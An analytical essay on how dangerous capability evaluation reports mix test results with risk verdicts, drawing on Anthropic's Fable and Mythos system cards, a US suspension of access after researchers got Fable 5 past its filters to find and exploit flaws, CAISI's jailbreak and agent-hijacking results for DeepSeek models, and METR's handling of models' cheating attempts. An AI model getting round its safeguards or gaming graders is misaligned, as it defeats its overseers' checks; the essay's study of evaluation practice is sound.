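# Separating capability findings from risk judgments in dangerous capability evaluation reports

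## What a dangerous capability report contains

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause harm on a very large scale, such as working on a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, often with outside help. They publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and also covers the safeguards (refusal training, filters, access limits and security measures) that restrict what users can get from it.

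A system card contains both capability findings and risk judgments, often in the same sentence and sometimes in a single word. A capability finding describes what the model did under given test conditions, such as scoring 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.221. A risk judgment is a conclusion about how likely or severe harm is, or whether it is acceptable.

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model as two products, which makes the difference unusually easy to see. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Fable has extra classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and a few other topics. When one triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers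 instead. The current versions are set up the same way, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic judged one set of weights fit for anyone to use with the filters on, but only for vetted organizations with them off. The underlying ability is the same in both cases, so the two risk judgments differ because of premises about actors (who would ask for what), obstacles (what else would stand in their way) and safeguards (how well the filters would hold). These premises are the connecting assumptions that lead from a capability finding to a risk judgment.

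The pair also shows that a score can reflect either the model or the filter. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of exploit development, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 was in effect taking the test. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a cybersecurity score of 76.3% in the Fable column, with a label attributing it to Mythos 5.2. Someone who stole the weights would get that performance, but a Fable customer often would not.

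### Who tests and who reads

Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house. For the June models it also drew on the AI testing nonprofit METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a panel from the consultancy Deloitte, among others. Outsiders supply evidence, but the developer formally decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold in its own policy. This decision is called the determination. At Anthropic, subject experts write up the findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides.

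Governments are among the readers of these reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, links part of the testing to a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Policy researchers, independent reviewers, other evaluators and journalists also read these reports. Journalists usually have room for little more than the verdict.

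Press coverage of the June release shows how verdicts can mislead when read without the capability findings. The photo caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), a Fortune story, said that Anthropic had initially deemed the model "too dangerous to release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in under three months. Both summarize Anthropic's decisions fairly, but someone who read only the verdicts might conclude that the model had become less capable. In fact, Anthropic had added safeguards, and Axios reported in the same item that the public version exceeded everything the company had released before.

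### Where the format came from

The system card has two precursors. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a one- to two-page record to each trained model, giving its intended uses and its measured performance across different groups of people. Their worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. They were mostly concerned with harm from errors, such as face recognition that failed on darker-skinned women. Their template had separate headings for "Quantitative Analyses" and "Ethical Considerations".

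In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed testing models for abilities that could contribute to damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They listed nine, including cyber-offense, deception and weapons acquisition. In their workflow, evaluation results feed into a risk assessment, which informs decisions about training, release and security. They also warned that testing a model cannot capture every risk, because much depends on the world around the model.

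Both proposals, then, kept measurement and judgment in different places. A present-day card does both jobs at once, at great length: the September one runs to more than 200 pages. (Anthropic also publishes separate risk reports, which argue for an overall level of risk across all its models.)

### From score to decision

Several statements connect a test result to a release, and each depends on the one before. The September card contains a complete set for one threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, with the model's help. Here the harm comes from already known chemical and biological weapons. The relevant capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards, is called CB-1.

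| Step | What Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1 | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 0.58 on a virology test with images; expert average 0.221 | Measurement |
| Ability | Notable performance on tasks relevant to known biological weapons | Measurement, plus a chosen cut-off |
| Threshold | The model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold" | Judgment about what the tests stand for |
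| Level of risk | Catastrophic risk is low but not negligible | Judgment about attackers and safeguards |
| Decision | Release Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards of Fable 5 | Judgment about what is acceptable |

Only the first row is a full measurement, one that an outsider with the same model and test could repeat. Even that result depends on the test conditions. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the virology test, and the update reversed the order of two older models, with Claude Opus 5 going from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, but a reader comparing cards would need to know about the changes.

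Inferring a model's ability from its score already takes judgment. Anthropic counts a result above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, but ability doesn't change abruptly at 0.80. Developers also have to judge whether a test measures what it is meant to. Another test checks whether the model can design DNA fragments that would get past commercial screening and still work, and the model met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic writes that it increasingly doubts whether results on this test are informative about biological viability, and it plans to drop the test.

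The next step, from the virology score to a judgment about CB-1, is a larger inference. Anthropic defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophe. The virology score measures how well the model answers questions on its own, not how much it helps such people make or use weapons. Anthropic concedes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes, and in the body of the card it places Mythos 5.1 in line with earlier models that it had "conservatively treated as having CB-1 capabilities". In the summary, Anthropic writes "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". Treating a model as if it had an ability is a sensible precaution, but stating that it has the ability is a claim about the model, and that claim is all that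 someone who reads only the summary will see.

The last two rows depend on the safeguards, and here a later step can also influence an earlier one. Anthropic explains that where it already has the necessary protections in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable way to allocate effort, because the answer would not change the release. However, it means a favorable risk judgment can reduce how much anyone learns about the capability.

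### One sentence, taken apart

The summary of the June card contains the clause "we think the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

*We think* marks the clause as a judgment, to Anthropic's credit.

The phrase *the unsafeguarded Mythos 5* mostly describes a test condition, but it also includes a small assumption that the tested model is similar to the final one. The expert probing and the weapons-related trials used an earlier version that Anthropic had not trained to refuse. Anthropic did not compare the two versions directly, but expected their relevant abilities to be broadly similar.

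*Uplift* means how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources such as web search. Claims about uplift have the most evidence behind them. In one trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet, and Anthropic reports an advantage for those with the model. In a separate exercise on a hypothetical crop disease, every team had the model, and two of the three teams of general biologists outscored all three teams with specialists. Graders who read the finished plans estimated that the work, done in 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team tried the task without AI.

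The word "can" in "can uplift" means that uplift is possible but doesn't specify how often it occurs. Five three-person teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios with the model and reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan. "Can uplift" fits that outcome, but it would also fit a much worse one.

The card does not quantify *significantly*, which might refer to time saved, the quality of a plan or the odds that an attack succeeds. Later, Anthropic writes that the model could "materially increase their chances of success", which is the strongest of these readings and the furthest from anything the trials measured.

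*Well-resourced threat actors* did not take part, so applying the results to them means assuming that a state weapons program lacks the kind of help the model gave to small teams working on paper, and that the program could get hold of the unsafeguarded model. Anthropic does give its reasoning for the second assumption. It says a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of success, for example by stealing the weights, though the company does not believe that such states are currently prioritizing this.

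The clause may well be true. A narrower capability finding from the same evidence would be that, with the model, two of three generalist teams outscored every specialist team on a 16-hour crop-disease task. Readers could dispute that finding by rerunning the exercise, but to dispute the original clause they would first have to work out whether they disagreed with the trials, the adverb or the assumptions about the attacker.

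### Words that make both claims

Some of the field's standard terms also mix capability findings with risk judgments. "Dangerous capability" sounds like a property of a model, as "flammable" is a property of a liquid. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). People tend to drop that condition when they shorten the phrase. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the condition explicit by counting a skill as dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The constraint belongs to a particular actor. Someone without centrifuges, for example, still has none after a model explains uranium enrichment. By CSIS's definition, therefore,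 nobody can establish a dangerous capability by testing the model alone.

The word "high" is especially ambiguous because it can be the name of a score. In the DNA screening test, Anthropic defines "high concern" as meeting all five criteria for all ten pathogens by every method, and "low concern" as meeting them for all ten by at least one method. Both are pass counts, although their names suggest a level of worry. OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" differently, as names for capability thresholds.

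"Meaningful uplift" can refer to different kinds of help, as the Mythos 5.1 card shows. Experts who probed the model rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The median rating among the biologists was 2, which means, in part, that the model "saves expert meaningful time". Of the chemists, two put the model level with a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0. In the card's summary, Anthropic writes that the model "could meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Evidence that the model saves experts time is only weak evidence that it could help a novice make a weapon.

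### How the mixture could mislead

Mixing capability findings with risk judgments could lead readers to overestimate the danger. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, in which AI had no significant effect on completing the multistage work. Reporting the first result as "uplift toward a bioweapon" would assume that writing the protocol is the hard part. The second result is a reason to doubt that assumption, at least for those models.

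A low risk rating can also hide a dangerous capability. Anthropic rates the risk from known weapons as "low" for Mythos 5.1, but that rating applies to a model with classifiers, access controls and protections against theft. A government worried about a similar model whose weights anyone can download needs to know what the model can do without those safeguards, so it can't rely on that rating.

The mixture can also make a conclusion impossible to test. In the June card, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behavior "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Readers could not have used any test score to determine which the company meant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card, complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe". He thought this mostly produces good decisions, and he agreed that the new model had not reached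 the next biological threshold, but he wanted to know what higher number would have put it there. Without an answer, an evaluator who repeats a test and gets a different score cannot tell whether the verdict should change.

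## Whether mixed reports distort later decisions

The stronger complaint against mixing findings with verdicts is that it leads to worse decisions, not just confused readers. Three episodes are documented in enough detail to check this claim. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public. In June the US government issued an order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. In 2025 a US government center published an evaluation of Chinese models alongside a political verdict. The public record shows fairly well what was measured in each case, but we can only guess whether a better-organized report would have changed the outcome, with more basis in some cases than in others.

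### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and offered it only to partners that maintain important software, under a program called Project Glasswing. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed this restriction largely to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had also held back a model in February 2019, when it withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November.

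A footnote in the card adds that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk. Under that policy, the card covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, but not cyberattacks, and concludes that the risks remain low. Anthropic therefore rated these risks low for the first model whose card it published without releasing the model generally. The cyber scores prompted that decision, but no capability threshold connected them to it.

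The scores were striking. Some came from Anthropic and its outside testers, and others from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Test | Result for Mythos Preview | Condition that affects its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles | Solved all 35 puzzles used, in every trial | Anthropic considers the test too easy to be informative |
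| CyberGym, 1,507 known flaws in open-source software | 0.83, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 | The model gets a description of each flaw |
| Exploiting flaws in the browser Firefox 147 | Far ahead of Opus 4.6 | The setup leaves out the browser's sandbox and other defenses, and almost every success used the same two bugs |
| AISI's expert-level puzzles | 73% success | Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation |
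| AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps against 16 for Opus 4.6 | No active defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms |
| Escaping a properly configured, fully patched sandbox | Found no novel exploits | Outside testers used an early version of the model |

Anthropic judged that these skills, if broadly available, could speed up attacks as well as defense. That is plausible, but it assumes that attackers would find and use flaws faster than defenders fixed them and that their targets would resemble the test networks, neither of which the tests establish. AISI put its inferences under a separate heading, "Implications". It concluded there that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

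Separating capability findings from risk judgments would almost certainly not have changed Anthropic's decision, because the company had access to the raw results and the people who produced them. If mixing the two did any harm, it was to outsiders who had to rely on the published account.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks to discuss the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met the country's big lenders that Friday. The next week, policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings had "far more questions than answers", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026). By April 22, a group convened by the Bank of England considered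 the industry "prepared", Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported.

The published findings contained little that the banks could use. None of Anthropic's examples concerned a financial institution, and the card's claim about attacks on whole networks covered only small ones with weak security. The banks at the Treasury meeting are presumably much harder targets. Still, a meeting takes little effort, and officials who waited for a test on a hardened bank network might have waited too long, so the decision to meet hardly seems distorted.

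The case for confusion about who had decided what is stronger. On Fox News that Friday, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, listed Anthropic's "agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials had "figured everything out" among the steps the government was taking. In the card, Anthropic presents the restriction as its own choice. If the card had named the finding that triggered the restriction and the finding that would end it, people could have checked both accounts against the card.

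### What the sceptics tested

The sharpest public challenge to Mythos Preview came from Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort works at AISLE, which has a competing system for finding software flaws, so he had a commercial interest in the answer. He isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased, added some context and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them with weights that anyone can download. All eight found Anthropic's flagship example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Their results differed sharply on a subtler flaw in a related system, where one model reconstructed the full problem and another called the code robust.

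Two days after the announcement, Fort added another test because a reader had pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. All six found the real flaw every time, but three also reported a flaw in the repaired code every time, and only one was right in all six of its runs. A model that reports a flaw in any code it is given will also find every real flaw, so this result considerably weakens the earlier one.

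He also wrote that his experiments did not show open models finding a flaw and building an exploit for it on their own. The Decoder's headline was *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

Fort had mostly tested detection, but Anthropic was more worried about exploitation. This became clear on May 22, when Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained the restriction from inside the company in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They wrote that Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but that they had been most concerned by its ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks. Fort had also placed the gap between Mythos and the small models roughly at the step from finding flaws to exploiting them. However, the April card repeatedly mentions discovery and exploitation together, so a sceptic could refute the claim about only one of them and appear to have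 refuted the decision to restrict the model.

Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI assessed exploit development and flaw discovery separately. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). On discovery, it found the size of the advance unclear. Companies using the model had reported far more flaws than before, but Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models with the same budget might have found many of them. In the heavily audited code library curl, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Fort's follow-up, *"Mythos"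 at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, also supports this doubt, reporting that his firm's system found three more confirmed flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it.

A card with separate findings for discovery and exploitation, and a statement of which one led to the restriction, would plausibly have prevented much of this argument, but part of the confusion came from the measurements. Some early benchmark comparisons used a weaker, preliminary version of Mythos Preview that was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and people concluded that the model was nothing special. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version and GPT-5.5 had each completed it in 3. For anyone comparing the two companies' models, the version number mattered more than a clearer separation of fact from judgment.

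Even a well-qualified finding can lose its qualifier within a day. Anthropic's researchers described thousands of flaws that they assessed as high or critical in severity. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*, outside contractors had manually reviewed 198 findings and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, a good result on a small part of the total. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* on the day of the announcement that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, without mentioning that the severity was the researchers' assessment. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary, and may well have thought so with the exact figures too.

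### The June suspension

The June decision looks more like one that a missing piece of evidence could have changed. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and on June 12 it received an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using either model. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the ban extended to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

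The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not specify the concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. More detail came on June 30 in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a method of getting Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws despite its filters, and in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. (The June 12 statement had mentioned only the flaws, which it called minor and previously known.)

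The capability finding was roughly that Fable 5, prompted in a particular way, found certain flaws and exploited one. The risk judgment was that foreign access to the model endangered national security. Getting from the finding to the judgment required assuming that the model provided something people could not easily get elsewhere.

Anthropic tested that assumption and reported that it was wrong. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight of the other models it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 could not have kept this ability from them.

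A report that separated the finding, the baseline (how other models do on the same task) and the judgment would have exposed the gap at once. Of the three cases, this one gives the strongest reason to think that format matters. But the story comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which had hundreds of millions of users to win back, and the government may have had reasons it did not share. Relations were already bad. In April, Bloomberg reported that the company was fighting in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. If officials mainly distrusted the company, a baseline would not have helped much.

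Anthropic's own earlier risk judgments may also have played a part, although no public evidence settles this. For two months, the company had said publicly that this class of model was too risky for general release without strong safeguards. An official who knew this and then heard that someone had got past the safeguards might reasonably conclude that the dangerous capabilities were now available. Anthropic later had to explain that getting past the filter on one task doesn't give access to everything the filter blocks. It wrote that the technique exposed no cyber ability unique to the Mythos models.

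The way the episode ended makes it harder still to say which judgment had been at work. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. In a letter of June 30, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that exporting the models no longer required a license, and users had them back the next day. Explanations for the reversal differ:

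- Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.
- New safeguards come first in the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.
- The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* credits a set of security commitments.

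These are compatible, but they would lead to different expectations about the next case. A developer that wants to avoid a suspension can't tell whether it needs a better filter, a closer relationship with the Commerce Department or both.

Anthropic built a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The company therefore made its product somewhat worse to stop something it maintained was not dangerous. It also reported, again without a supporting figure, that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

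The episode's more useful result is a proposal for scoring such bypasses, which Anthropic has started drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Evaluators would rate how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. The first rating requires the comparison with existing tools that mattered in June, and on Anthropic's evidence the Amazon finding would have scored low. Some of the companies drafting the scale sell the products it would be applied to.

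### DeepSeek and the Commerce Department

CAISI had published its own mixture of measurement and verdict nine months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a press release of September 30, 2025, from the standards agency that houses the center, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Several of the findings were specific:

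- With a common technique for getting past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US reference models.
- Software agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task, in a simulated environment.
- The best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
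- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did.

The judgment came in the second paragraph, before any of these numbers. Lutnick was quoted calling the evaluation one of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that American AI dominates and concluded that the results show why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted."

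The release alone supports the charge that this mixes measurement with policy. CAISI tested three models from one developer, but Lutnick's conclusion covers every model made outside the United States. The choice of subject was also political, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition. This doesn't make the 94% figure wrong, but it gives readers who distrust the Commerce Secretary a reason to distrust the figure too. That is unfortunate, because the figure would matter as much to a company choosing a model in Paris as to one in Ohio.

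The cyber result is the oddest. Anthropic treated Mythos Preview's unusually high scores on cyber tasks as a reason to withhold it, while the release counted low scores on cyber tasks among the shortcomings of DeepSeek's models. Both readings can make sense, because a defender shopping for tools wants a high score, while an official worried about attackers would welcome a low one in a model that anyone can download. The score alone doesn't determine which reading applies, and the release never separates the two.

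It is unclear what decision followed. The release contains no ban or purchasing rule, only a warning against reliance, so any effect would be on the many companies and agencies choosing a model. The press did report the warning along with the scores. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), a story in the trade publication TechRepublic, put the words "dangerous and shortsighted" directly under its headline.

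CAISI could easily have separated its capability findings from the risk judgments by publishing the results under a neutral title and leaving the Secretary to comment elsewhere. A bank deciding whether to build an agent on DeepSeek's model would probably have made the same choice either way, because the hijacking result is a good reason not to build one. Separation might have mattered for readers who reject the evaluation as propaganda before reaching that result.

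### Experiments on readers

These cases are well-documented anecdotes, but they can't establish cause and effect, because we can't observe what would have happened in June 2026 with a better report. Causal evidence requires holding the findings fixed, varying the interpretation, and comparing what readers conclude, as medical researchers have done.

Spin is a way of presenting results that makes a treatment look better than the data warrant. In a 2014 trial, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues took abstracts of cancer trials that had found no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome but were written up to suggest otherwise. They rewrote each abstract without the spin and randomly assigned 300 clinical researchers to read one version or the other. According to the systematic review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, readers of the spun abstracts rated the treatment 0.71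 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous but were more interested in reading the full paper.

That is a small effect with a wide interval, and the lower end is close to zero. Any effect is still a little surprising, because these readers were specialists and could see the numbers. Officials reading about virology or browser exploits are usually further from their own expertise, which might make them rely more on the interpretation or make them more cautious. We can't tell which from the trial.

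The spun abstracts were misleading, whereas a risk judgment in a system card may be sound. The rewritten abstracts also still had conclusions, but accurate ones. The trial therefore shows that a slanted interpretation can change expert readers' judgments, but not that removing the interpretation would improve them. The argument for reporting findings alone needs evidence of that improvement.

Evidence about actual decisions is thinner. Of the 35 reports in the review, two looked at how spin affects readers' interpretation, and only one of those concerned decisions. That study compared published articles on antidepressants for anxiety with the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of the same trials. The agency had judged the results questionable or negative for three trials that were not positive and whose articles contained spin. This mildly supports giving outsiders the data, since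 a regulator with its own review reached a less favorable view than the articles did, but three trials are too few to show how often that happens.

Spin is at least common enough to matter. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* reviewed 93 heart trials without a significant main result and found spin in the conclusions of 48% of the abstracts and 54% of the main texts. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* notes that clinicians and policymakers often rely heavily on abstracts and conclusions because reading whole papers takes too long. Readers of long system cards are surely tempted to do the same. Spin appeared in the heart trial reports despite their field's reporting standards and outside peer review, so AI developers writing about their own products are unlikely to do much better.

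### The case for including the verdict

There is a respectable argument that evaluators should state their verdict prominently, and the cases supply some evidence for it.

One reason is that risk judgments draw attention. The Treasury Secretary called in bank chiefs because a company had looked at its results and decided not to sell the product to the public. A CyberGym score of 0.83 alone probably would not have prompted that meeting. If the danger was real, the company's decision gave defenders time that a table of scores would not have.

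The other reason is that readers who get no interpretation will make one up. AISI's post is a nearly ideal example of separation, and journalists still reported it quite differently. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* puts quotation marks around a word that AISI's post doesn't contain. UC Today, a workplace technology site, stressed that the model was broadly comparable to its competitors on isolated tasks. The data supported both stories, since no model had finished the 32-step attack before and the scores on the easier puzzles were close together.

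An evaluator can also know things about a test that the score doesn't show. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which is set in an industrial control system. AISI warned that this failure didn't show such systems were safe from the model, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the exercise and never properly faced the industrial part. The warning was justified, as the newer version completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

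AISI's warning about Cooling Tower, however, is an interpretation of what the test measured. It doesn't address how likely an attack is or whether anyone should release the model. Evaluators can put explanations like this beside the score and still keep the verdict on harm separate. The argument from attention doesn't require mixing findings with verdicts either. A developer can state its verdict prominently on page one, as long as readers can find the measurements and the assumptions that connect them to the verdict.

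The argument does count against publishing scores and leaving readers to interpret them. In a fair experiment, researchers would give officials the same results in three versions (verdict mixed in, verdict in its own section, no verdict) and ask what the officials would do. The researchers would then change one result and see whose decisions changed.

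## Writing a capability finding that can be checked

Readers can't check the capability finding "GPT-6.2 Astra outperforms expert virologists" because it doesn't identify the test, the version of the model or the experts. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests AI models, provides the details for a better one. On the Virology Capabilities Test, an early variant of OpenAI's model with its biological classifiers switched off answered about 61% of questions correctly, excluding any it refused, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. Readers could accept that finding whether they expect AI-assisted bioweapons within a year or think they are a fantasy.

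### The items a finding needs

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out what a report must include for outsiders to assess a result like this. It is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and was revised after feedback from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories. For each criterion, a report gets 1 point for meeting it in full, 0.5 for meeting a specified minimum and 0 otherwise. Five categories cover the test itself, and the sixth covers how evaluators interpret their results.

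| Category | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | Capability and threat model the test informs; whether a score could be strong evidence either way; a sample question and answer | Why the test suits the capability; which scores would count, and whether the evaluator chose them in advance; how typical the sample is |
| Construction and grading (9) | Number of items, answer format, origin of the answer key, who or what graded | How the evaluator chose any subset, changes to the designer's method, quality control, agreement between graders |
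| Elicitation (3) | Model versions, active safeguards, prompting, tools | Estimated difference from the released model, effort spent getting past safeguards, limits on time and computing |
| Performance (3) | Suitable statistics, usually the mean and maximum, with uncertainty; results under other conditions, or a statement that there are none | Number of runs, reasons for the choice of statistics |
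| Baseline (5) | Number and qualifications of the people tested, their scores, time and resources; or a reason for having no human baseline, and another comparison | Recruitment, incentives, uncertainty in the human scores |

A high STREAM score means only that the reporting is good. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can comply with STREAM even if its tests and risk assessments are badly flawed, as long as it gives outside reviewers enough information to notice the flaws.

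Threat relevance comes closest to a risk judgment, but readers can use it without sharing the evaluator's view of the danger. An evaluator might explain that a test measures troubleshooting in virology experiments because novices trying to make a known pathogen would probably get stuck there. Readers who think novices would get stuck somewhere else can still trust the score.

Changing the grading rule can affect a result more than switching to a new model. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefense newsletter, METR got three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, over 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours if the affected data are excluded. METR considered none of them a robust measurement. Any one of these figures would have been accurate, but readers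 could not have used it without knowing the grading rule.

Automated grading needs its own check. McCaslin and colleagues note that AI graders have recognized answers from their own model family and scored them more favorably. *Best Practice*, from the government testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends comparing the grader's scores with human judgments on a representative sample.

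Percentages from small tests are less precise than they look. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, is 74% to 89%, so a second model that gets 87 right may be no better. If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question is more precise. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the same interval for 83 out of 100, and gives 60% to 92% for 17 out of 21. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many questions.

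Evaluators should report both the number of questions and the number of runs, because each affects a different kind of uncertainty. Giving a model the same 100 questions ten times shows how much its answers vary from run to run, but not how it would do on a different 100 questions.

Readers also need to know about runs that ended for some other reason. AISI tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Reporting GPT-6 Astra's result as "11 of 12" without explanation would make the infrastructure problem look like a model failure, while reporting that it completed "every run" would hide the problem. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true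 success rate as low as about 76%, the lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval.

A model can score above or below a baseline depending on which statistic is used. In sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, an invented model averages 47.3% and scores 68.8% on its best run, while 15 experts average 62%. The average describes the model's usual behavior, and the maximum gives some idea of what a persistent user might get. The experts had eight hours and internet access, and they earned $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. Unpaid volunteers with less time would probably have scored lower, which would have made the same model look better.

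### Three reports from spring 2025

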